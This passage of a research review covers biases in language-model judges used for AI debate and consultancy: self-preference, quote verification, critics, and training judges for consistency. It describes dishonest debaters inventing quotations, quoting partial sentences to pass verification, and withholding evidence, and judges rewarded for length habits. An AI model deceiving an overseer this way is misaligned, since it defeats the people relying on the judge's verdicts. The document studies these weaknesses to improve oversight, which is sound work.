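Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. To check that fine-tuning hadn't created the link, they trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. In another test they labelled each summary with its author, sometimes falsely. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary carried their own name on one of the two sets of articles. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set, or with Llama 2. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*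 (2026) also reports an effect of such labels. Debate judges don't normally see the names of the models arguing, so the results on unlabelled text are more relevant here.

### Correcting for quality

A model that always picks its own summaries is judging correctly if they are always better. To distinguish correct judgment from bias, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's choices with a "gold" judgment, the majority vote of three models from other families on which of two answers was better. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who tested fake references.)

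The DBG score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold win rate for the same answers. If δ is the difference in quality between the two answers and *b* is the judge's bias towards its own, both in log-odds, the score is the average over all questions of

σ(δ + *b*) − σ(δ),

where σ converts log-odds to a probability. The score is zero when *b* is zero, however good the judge's own answers are.

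The correction can change which judge appears biased. The gold judges preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to those of Llama 3.1-70B in 54.5% of pairs. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3%, which gives it a DBG score of −2.2 points. Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0%, so it overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would have looked slightly biased towards its own answers.

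The gold judgments are a reasonable standard on average but are less reliable for single pairs. On 100 pairs, the gold judges preferred one model's answers 66% of the time and human annotators did so 63% of the time, but the two groups agreed on only 74 pairs.

Chen and colleagues also found that larger models had lower scores, and they recommended using larger models as judges. Among Qwen2.5 models compared with Llama 3.1-70B, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion scored 2.1.

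A judge with no self-preference could also get a score like 41.7. Suppose a small model's answers are worse than its opponent's in 90% of pairs, and it guesses when judging them. It will pick its own answers 50% of the time, while the gold judges pick them 10% of the time, so its DBG score is 40 points.

### Comparing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a test around the problem that a judge voting for its own wrong answer may be confused rather than biased. A judge that answers a question wrongly probably also has trouble judging other answers to it. This problem remains even when researchers know the correct answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with known answers, but still counted votes for the judge's own wrong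 answers as harmful self-preference.

The test starts from a preference score. Let *s*(*x*, A, B) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B to question *x*, averaged over both orders. When A is the judge's own answer and B comes from an opponent, the average score has a different meaning depending on which answer is better:

- Legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the average over questions where the judge's own answer is better.
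- Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average over questions where the judge's own answer is worse.

If Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, the judge's overall bias towards itself is

(1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP).

The first term is the undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the second is the deserved credit it fails to give them. For the guessing judge above, Acc is 0.1 and both averages are 0.5, so the result is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, the same 40 points.

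To find out whether authorship matters, Roytburg and colleagues took each question on which the judge's answer had lost to the opponent's. They then looked for a third model whose answer had lost to the same opponent on the same question, and had the judge compare that answer with the opponent's. The matched difference is

Δ(*x*) = *s*(*x*, judge's own answer, opponent's answer) − *s*(*x*, third model's answer, opponent's answer).

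Both comparisons involve the same question, opponent and judge, and the judge should vote for the opponent in both. If the judge is merely confused, it should vote for the two losing answers about equally often, so the average difference should be near zero. A positive average means the judge favours its own losing answers.

One of the tests used QuALITY, the source of the questions in Khan and colleagues' debates, although here the judge could read the story. Qwen2.5-7B showed no evidence of self-preference in this test (p = 1.000). It gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0%, which alone could look like substantial self-preference. But the matched difference was −6.5 points, so it must have given other models' wrong answers about 36.5%. The paper's table lists the change from the first figure to the second as −121.7%, which is (−6.5 − 30.0)/30.0.

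The results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes show what the DBG score did not capture. In each row, the opponent is Llama 3.1-70B and the questions are everyday requests. The middle column is the first column minus the last.

| Judge | Probability for its own losing answer | Probability for another model's losing answer | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
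| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model was close to guessing, regardless of who had written the losing answer. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but was about twice as likely to vote for a losing answer if it had written that answer itself. Larger judges therefore have lower DBG scores because they make fewer errors, even though the errors they still make favour their own answers more.

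### How much of the effect survives?

Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies, including that of Panickssery and colleagues, and report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average. Their abstract seems to apply the 89.6% to the results that stay statistically significant, but they state clearly in the body of the paper that only the remaining 10.4% exceeds the baseline.

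The paper's main table has 54 combinations of judge and dataset. Self-preference remains statistically significant in 28 of them, or 52%, close to the abstract's figure of 51%. The matched difference is zero or negative in 21 of the 54.

The 89.6% is the average percentage drop across 50 of the rows. It excludes the four rows on news summaries, which would raise the average to 93.5%. Some rows drop by more than 100% because the difference turns negative, as with Qwen2.5-7B on QuALITY. Capping each drop at 100% would lower the average over the same 50 rows to about 85%. Neither choice changes the conclusion much.

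The original measure's starting point matters more. It counts every vote for the judge's own losing answer as self-preference, so any judge that makes mistakes would score above zero. Unsurprisingly, most of the measured self-preference disappears when the judge's general errors are subtracted. The remainder can still be large. Llama 3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 23.3 points more than other models' wrong answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the gap for Qwen2.5-72B was 20.0 points on a set of mathematics problems.

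On the news summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured other models' losing summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. This reverses the original finding, but the gap may overstate the reversal because the other models were newer. For GPT-4, they included Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, whose summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both lost.

A judge could also favour its own wrong answer because it still rates that answer as correct, without preferring its own writing. Roytburg and colleagues partly tested this by keeping only third models that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so only the reasoning differed. On average across mathematics, programming and exam questions, three of the eleven judges (Llama 3.3-70B and the two largest Qwen2.5 models) still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points. The other eight showed no such preference.

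### Newer evidence of self-preference

Three other studies from 2026 found self-preference in at least some judges, each with a different comparison.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human annotators and control judges on the same pairs of answers. In nine of twelve combinations of a judge with a model from its own family, the judge favoured that model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points more than the comparison group did. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for answers by GPT-4, so the bias can extend to older models in the judge's family. But family membership doesn't predict the effect reliably. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own.

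In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to hold quality constant. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored twenty other models' answers to 100 everyday requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Human experts sorted deliberately difficult cases into groups of equal quality and agreed with the score-based classification for 79.8% of pairs.

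Each judge then compared its own answers with equally good ones, in both orders. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picked its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ is the share in which it picked a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. For LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, β was 0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229, so that model clearly favoured the answers of others. Eight of the twenty judges favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves, and three were close to zero.

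A judge that guesses would get a β near zero, so this design avoids the problem with the DBG score. The baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either outside answer can be the designated one, so the baseline is about half the share of outside pairs on which the judge's verdict is stable. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still get a positive β.

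*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models of the three studies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written which. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank from the other seven models and subtracted the rank from the model that wrote it. If the others placed an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it placed it third, the difference is 2.

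All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. Each answer had seven competitors, so this is equivalent to beating about another 17% of them. Guessing is an unlikely explanation, because a judge that guessed would rank a strong answer of its own too low.

However, the model's medical opinions may explain part of the result. A model that gives weight to a certain drug interaction will mention it in its own answer and mark down answers that omit it. It could therefore favour its own answer without recognising it, as a doctor might when grading anonymous exam papers that include her own.

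| Study | What the judge's preference for its own text is compared with | What else could explain a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and colleagues | The same judge's preference for another model's losing answer | The judge's own answer was the better of the two losing answers |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | The preferences of people and control judges on the same pairs | Poor judgement, or a taste for a certain style |
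| Yang and colleagues | The same judge's choices between equally good answers by others | A taste for a style that the judge also writes in |
| Ansari and colleagues | Other judges' ranking of the same answer | Opinions about medicine that the judge's answer reflects |

These studies make it hard to dismiss self-preference as a measurement error, but they don't show that judges recognise their own text. A preference for familiar text could produce the same effect. According to Ansari and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues found that model judges rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own writing is usually predictable to it. Writing by a related model may be predictable too, which would help explain why judges favour models from their own family.

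### When it matters in a debate

All of these experiments compared answers or summaries, not opposing arguments, so the size of the effect in debates is uncertain. It should depend heavily on which models are debating.

If both debaters are copies of one model, a judge's preference for that model's writing helps both sides equally, even when the judge is a third copy. Khan and colleagues measured judge accuracy in debates of this kind, so a simple preference for one author can't explain the 76% accuracy they found. In consultancy, the judge reads only one text, so nothing offsets the preference, and a judge that favours its own kind of prose may accept the text too readily when it is wrong.

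Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament between four models from more than one family, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive debater. It may have argued best, but because GPT-4-Turbo was the only judge, the tournament could not rule out that it also gained from judging its own text.

Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a judge's preference for its own writing, because the preference applies wherever the judge's text appears. Suppose the evidence favours Claude's answer by 0.3 in log-odds, and GPT-4 as judge adds 0.5 for its own writing. GPT-4's answer then leads by 0.2 whichever answer comes first, and the judge is 55% sure of the wrong answer.

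A second debate in which the two debaters swap answers would help. In that debate, the evidence favours GPT-4's side by 0.3 and the judge's preference adds 0.5, so the correct answer leads by 0.8. Averaging the two debates gives the correct answer a lead of 0.3, which is what the evidence supports. This corrects the verdict on the question, but if the verdicts served as training rewards, GPT-4 would still earn too much because it receives the extra 0.5 in both debates.

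### Remedies

The most obvious remedy is to use a judge that wrote neither argument. The judge should also come from a different family than either debater, since GPT-5 favours GPT-4's answers. Even that may not be enough, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other families.

The judges in Ansari and colleagues' main experiment favoured their own writing even though they didn't see the authors' names. Revealing the names reduced the effect slightly, by 0.09 places. Leaving out the scoring criteria didn't remove it either.

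Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict has mixed results. In the matched test, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference on exam questions from 10.3 points to −4.8, but raised Qwen2.5-14B's self-preference on mathematics from −2.8 to 18.4.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison. The judge chose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the majority decided the verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in four judges with strong self-preference. Most of that reduction came from LongCat-Flash, whose bias fell by 69.9%, so the reduction in the other three must have averaged less than 20%.

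Paraphrasing is meant to remove the familiar style. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same "attractive" style. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1-70B. Some of the drop could have come from the rewriting making the two answers more equal in quality, which would move the gold win rate towards 50% and lower even a guessing judge's score. Running the matched test on the rewritten answers would show whether the preference had weakened.

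In a debate, paraphrasing could also damage the evidence, so the rewriting model would have to leave every verified quotation unchanged. Even then, it might make the surrounding argument stronger or weaker.

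## Does it help to make judges check the evidence?

A judge who can check a claim has less need to rely on its length or confident tone. In the debates about hidden stories, the judge can't read the source, so Khan and colleagues had a program do part of the checking.

### How quote verification works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The debater writes an argument and puts tags around any words taken from the story.
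2. A program strips the punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and from the story, then searches the story for exactly those words in that order.
3. If the program finds them, it marks the quotation as verified. Otherwise it marks the quotation as unverified.
4. The judge reads the argument with these marks in place, and with an instruction to trust only verified quotations. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

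Suppose the advocate for "bounty hunters" invents a line in which the ship's machine names the hunters who hired it. The program finds no match and marks the line as unverified. Without the program, the judge could not tell the invented line from a real one. Khan and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could then invent a whole alternative story in which the wrong answer is right. Fake references similarly swayed judges in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, but here the source is available, so a program can catch the invention.

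Debaters invented some quotations. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as fake if it was longer than seven words and shared no wording with the story, and they found more fakes among the weaker debaters.

### Quotations without arguments

To see how much the quotations mattered, the team ran debates and consultancies with arguments only, quotations only, or both, using GPT-4-Turbo in every role. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone.

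This is probably because free prose helps the side with the wrong answer more. That side can explain away an awkward passage or lie about the plot, but when it can only quote the story, it has to find passages that support a false answer.

This result is a problem for debate, because the rebuttals meant to expose a lie are also free prose. On these questions, a judge would have done better with two sets of quotations and no debate. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because arguments are more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

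Quotations alone would probably do worse on other questions. The team judged that in 26% of the wrong human verdicts in debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and that in 14% it required large inferences beyond the text, which someone has to spell out for the judge.

### Judges who ignore the marks

Marking quotations as verified or unverified helps only if the judge pays attention to the marks, and at first the model judge didn't. Khan and colleagues tested this on 150 questions by relabelling one side's verified quotations as unverified. If the judge were following the marks, accuracy should rise when the wrong side's quotations are relabelled and fall when the right side's are. With the original instructions, accuracy hardly changed in either case.

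The team then explained the marks in more detail and reminded the judge of them when it reasoned about its verdict. After that, accuracy moved in both directions as it should. The team still lists the problem among the remaining biases of its model judges, which sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite being told not to.

Deleting unverified quotations before the judge reads the debate would avoid relying on the judge to follow instructions. But it would also hide when a debater had made something up, which is useful for the judge to know. Some unverified quotations are honest mistakes, since a single miscopied word makes an exact match fail.

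### A genuine quotation that misleads

A match proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they support the claim. In the alien ship debate, both advocates quoted the same plea by the machine, and a program would have verified the quote for both.

Quoting only part of a sentence can reverse its meaning. If a story contains the line "I never said the captain was lying", a debater can quote "the captain was lying" and the program will verify it. Since the program ignores punctuation, a debater could also pass off a character's question as a statement.

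Michael and colleagues print a debate that shows a subtler case. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, and the debater defending it quotes Pashkov at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

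The quotation is genuine, but it is less conclusive than it seems because Pashkov is speaking to people he is about to betray. Later in the story, the authorities find an invoice in a stolen car, where Pashkov left it after taking it from the Cubans, and the Cubans complain that a Russian has framed them. The honest debater quoted these passages.

| Point in the debate | Judge's probability for the correct answer |
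|---|---|
| Before any arguments | 50% |
| After the opening statements | 30% |
| After the second round | 60% |
| After the third round | 99% |

The judge explained the final verdict by noting that the honest debater's quotations all came from later in the story and that the opponent hadn't contested them. The judge could see that they came later because the screen listed the quotations in story order. The judge had also asked twice for the full passage around the sale, but it exceeded the quotation limit, so the debater supplied only part of it. A quotation limit that keeps debates short can therefore also prevent the judge from seeing context.

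In a consultancy on the same question, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the same line. The consultant had no opponent to point to the invoice, and the judge got the question wrong. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

Matching also requires a source that everyone accepts. A story is the authority on questions about its own content, but in a debate on a scientific question, a debater could accurately quote a mistaken paper. Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. They add that a strong model may know things that it can't quote from any source.

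### Evidence that nobody quotes

A debater can also mislead by leaving things out, and checking quotations won't reveal the omission. Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 of each, and tagged the causes, allowing more than one per verdict.

| Cause | Wrong consultancy verdicts | Wrong debate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | Does not apply |
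| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 20% | 46% |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 20% | 38% |
| Dishonest side played to a false intuition of the judge | 24% | 29% |
| Judge stopped after a single round | 8% | 25% |

Missing evidence is the most common problem in both columns. Dishonest consultants withheld it from the judge, while honest debaters had it but failed to use it. Michael and colleagues expect that as experts become more skilled, the withholding will get worse and the debaters' omissions will become less of a problem, which is part of their case for debate.

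Judges saw more quoted text in consultancies than in debates but were right less often. Consultants quoted an average of 402 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for two debaters combined, and by the end judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more because judges had little reason to trust anything else they wrote. In a debate, an unsupported claim gains some credibility if the opponent can't refute it.

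With practice, the judges learned to look for what a consultant might be hiding. They asked for the lines around a quotation, or for passages from parts of the story that the consultant hadn't mentioned. They also presented the rival explanation to the consultant and asked for evidence against it. Asking for evidence in favour of the other answer worked less well, because a dishonest consultant could reply that there was none, and an honest consultant would often say the same.

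An opponent who has read the story can do this searching better than the judge, but only if the judge gives the opponent a chance to respond. In a third of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge had ended the debate either after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could answer the judge's latest reasoning. Michael and colleagues propose requiring at least one more round in both situations.

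### Criticism that the judge can test

When the judge can see all the material, a debater can point to an error and the judge can look for it directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this case with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct.

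In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. In debate, a critic also read the solution and stated whether it agreed. Neither side had to defend an answer it thought was wrong, so consultancy was a fairer comparison than in the earlier experiments.

The team measured the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two classes, let *h* be the number of solutions the judge rightly puts in that class, *f* the number it wrongly puts there, and *m* the number that belong there but that it misses. Then

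F1 = 2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts everything is 70% accurate, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41. A judge that accepts 60 of the correct solutions and rejects 20 of the incorrect ones is 80% accurate and has a macro-F1 of 0.76. The measure therefore penalises a judge that agrees with every proposer, which accuracy can fail to do.

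The table shows how adding the critic changed macro-F1. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
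| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

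Most of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about the same share of correct ones as before. This is the more valuable improvement for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the reasoning that produced it.

### Verifying and summarising

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must classify solutions better than the judge does when shown only the solution, and the judge must treat the criticism as a claim to test.

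Suppose a critic objects that a program gives the wrong output for a list with one item. A judge that verifies the objection will trace the program on such a list and check the output. A judge that summarises the arguments will note that the proposer considers the program correct and the critic does not, then decide which of them sounds more believable. The second judge treats the criticism as testimony, so it is open to the biases that affect how people and models weigh testimony.

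Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The two unsuccessful critics classified solutions about as well as their judges did, and the judges checked less after a critic had spoken. Judges checked even less often when they saw only the opening statements of a debate, at rates of 16% for gpt-oss-20B and 25% for Qwen3-4B.

Being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough to make a model's criticism helpful. The stronger model had this advantage in all five pairings, but its criticism didn't help in two of them.

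The two conditions always held or failed together, so the experiment can't show that both are necessary. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's. A judge that always copied the critic's verdict would also match the critic's score, so the evidence that these judges were checking comes from the team's review of their written reasoning. In the other two pairings, the judges had less to gain from the critic, however carefully they checked. Pairing a strong critic with a judge that only summarises would help separate the explanations.

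Elasky and colleagues describe this result as a hypothesis supported by five pairings, and acknowledge that the successful pairings also contained the most capable models. They add that their test for when debate will help doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides. This is probably partly because their critic was free to agree, so its disagreement was informative, whereas a debater assigned to oppose a solution will object whether it is right or wrong.

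Reading the rebuttals gave judges no measurable advantage over seeing only the solution and the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict with and without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique may therefore be enough for labelling solutions, and it takes less compute. Elasky and colleagues didn't train any models on the verdicts, so rebuttals could still be useful in training.

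Rebuttals may also matter more when the judge can't test an objection directly. In the debate about Pashkov, the judge favoured the wrong answer after the opening statements and changed sides only after the next round.

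## Can training, instructions or more judges reduce bias?

Answer swapping, word limits and quotation marks change what the judge reads. Developers can also change the judging itself by giving a model judge different instructions, training it, correcting its stated confidence or adding more judges. Some of these methods also work with people.

### Better instructions

In April 2026, Soumik compared nine strategies on five model judges. These are the four main ones:

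- **Swapping:** the judge reads each pair in both orders, and a disagreement counts as a tie.
- **Rubric:** the judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and gives a separate verdict.
- **Step by step:** the judge writes out an analysis before its verdict.
- **Combined:** the judge does the analysis and the rubric together, in both orders.

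The first test used 400 pairs of chat answers that people had already judged. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Judge | Plain instructions | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
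| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The combined strategy helped three judges and made almost no difference to the other two. Three gains remain significant after a correction for testing 20 combinations: the combined strategy for Claude and Gemini Flash, and step-by-step analysis for Claude. (Two passages of the paper give the number as two, but its own p-values support three.)

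The second test is closer to a debate. It used about 200 pairs of answers in which one was clearly better and the other was superficially appealing.

| Judge | Plain instructions | Swapping | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 74.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0 | 78.5 | 82.0 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.5 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
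| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 62.3 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

Here swapping lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points, and Soumik advises against using it on such material. But the loss comes largely from the scoring. Every pair has a right answer, so a tie always counts as an error, and the swapping rule can change a verdict only into a tie. If GPT-4o reversed itself on 22% of pairs, it would be right in one of the two orders each time, so a single reading would score on average about 11 points more than the swapping rule, which is the gap in the table. Giving half credit for each reversal, as Khan and colleagues did, would remove the penalty.

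Step-by-step analysis never lowered a judge's score in either test. It also weakened the preference for markdown formatting, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, on a scale where 0 means no preference. No strategy reduced length bias in every judge.

Some recent models still have position bias. Soumik concludes that it has become negligible because none of the five judges scored above 0.04, but he measured it with two identical answers, which a judge can easily see deserve a tie. When Claude compared different answers in both orders, 32.8% of its combined verdicts were ties, or 12.5% with the better instructions. In *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly prefers the second slot, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash has a much weaker preference for it. The order affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict on 142 pairs. The second slot won both times in 68 of these and the first slot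 in 38.

Reasoning before the verdict may also make a judge's reversals more extreme. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) measured how far a judge's two judgements of a pair differed when the order changed. Judging without prior reasoning always reduced the average squared gap, even when it increased the average gap. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the judges that reasoned first must have had more extreme reversals. A model that has just argued for one answer may commit to it too strongly, which would fit the confident reversals that Khan and colleagues saw.

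### Checklists from the courtroom

Courts often give jurors a list of questions for weighing testimony, such as whether the witness could see the event, whether the witness gains from the outcome and whether other evidence agrees. A similar list for the alien ship debate might ask:

- Does the quotation support the claim, or only mention the same subject?
- Has the other side answered this point?
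- Would the argument be as convincing in half the words, without the technical terms?

The rubric in Soumik's study is the nearest test of this idea on model judges, and it helped little. It changed agreement by between −1.0 and +2.2 points in the first test, and lowered Llama's agreement by 8 points in the second. His judges could ignore their own scores when giving the verdict. In the structured comparison by Yang and colleagues, the majority of five criteria decided the verdict, and self-preference fell. A checklist may therefore work better when the answers determine the result, though one study measured agreement and the other measured self-preference.

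A checklist may make human judges doubt everything equally. A judge who trusts both debaters less will be less confident but will often pick the same side. To detect this, experimenters could put a misleading quotation on the correct side in some debates and on the wrong side in others. A useful checklist should lower the win rate of whichever side has the misleading quotation, without making judges trust sound quotations less.

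### Training on correct answers

Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 samples from debates between people, collected by Michael and colleagues. They removed the human judge's last comment, which often revealed who was winning. Training the model to produce only the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy to about that of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judge's written reasoning first lowered its accuracy. The team thinks deliberation is hard for language models, and that copying a person's reasoning keeps them from learning to do it efficiently.

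Putting examples in the instructions helped a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. It gained about 6 points when given two to four past debates with their correct answers, half of them with the answer positions swapped. More examples gave no further gain or made its results worse, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse with any examples at all. Using debates that human judges had got wrong as examples was no better than choosing debates at random.

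These results from early 2024 concern accuracy, and a judge can become more accurate without becoming less biased. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) explains why. In the dominant method of training judges, reinforcement learning, the judge writes some reasoning and a verdict *c*, and earns

*R* = 1 if *c* matches the correct verdict, and 0 otherwise.

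The reward gives the same credit to every word the judge wrote. If the correct answer is the longer one in 65% of the training pairs, a judge that always picks the longer answer as "more thorough" is rewarded 65% of the time, and training strengthens that habit. The training data may include a written explanation of why one answer is better, but this reward doesn't use it.

### Rewarding verdicts that survive a swap

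Training can discourage position bias directly by rewarding a judge only when it picks the better answer in both orders. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained two of Meta's Llama models as judges this way, showing them every pair in both orders and giving a reward of 1 only if both verdicts were correct. If each correct verdict were rewarded separately, a judge that always picked the first answer would be rewarded half the time. Under the *J1* rule it would never be rewarded, and a judge that guessed at random would be rewarded on a quarter of the pairs.

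The 22,000 training pairs needed no human labels. For each of 17,000 everyday requests, a language model slightly altered the request and answered the altered version. That response served as the worse answer to the original request. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer was a solution with the wrong result.

The table shows how often the judges were right in both orders on two sets of test pairs. JudgeBench contains hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and FollowBenchEval tests whether answers obey detailed instructions.

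| Judge | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, untrained | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, trained | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, untrained | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3-70B, trained | 60.0% | 69.3% |

Both models improved a good deal, although the small one had started close to the 25% expected from guessing. The score can rise because a judge is more consistent or because it knows more, so these figures don't show how much of the gain is reduced bias. Whitehouse and colleagues also compared their judges with models trained on the same pairs by an earlier method. With that method, the 70B model scored 56.6% and 65.4%, so most of its gain didn't depend on the new method. But the earlier method didn't improve the small model's score on JudgeBench.

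The team also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so it can't have a position bias. This design suits separate chat answers better than debates, because a rebuttal makes little sense without the speech it answers.

Training alone doesn't guarantee that a judge's scores will stay stable when the answer order changes. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several trained judges under different answer orders. RRM-7B's score changed by 46.2 points on one benchmark, and RM-R1-7B's by 11.9 points on another. The paper's own judge stayed stable. Its developers had randomised the order during training, but they had also built it differently, so the randomisation may not fully explain its stability.

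The same approach could target other biases. Developers could take debates with known answers, add padding or an invented expert to one side, and reward the judge for picking the correct answer. They would have to alter the correct side as often as the wrong one. If the padding always appeared on the wrong side, the judge would learn to vote against long arguments, which is also a bias.

### A judge trained for debates

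In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a version of GPT-4-Turbo as a judge because the untrained model was overconfident and too agreeable. Its overconfidence mattered because they wanted to use the judge's confidence as a reward for debaters. The untrained model also sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time.

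Researchers trained a language model judge on human verdicts from the experiments of Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. The model learned to state its confidence in words, but those statements were less reliable than the probabilities it assigned to each debater's name, so the researchers used the probabilities. On debates and consultancies not used in training, the new judge was more accurate and better calibrated.

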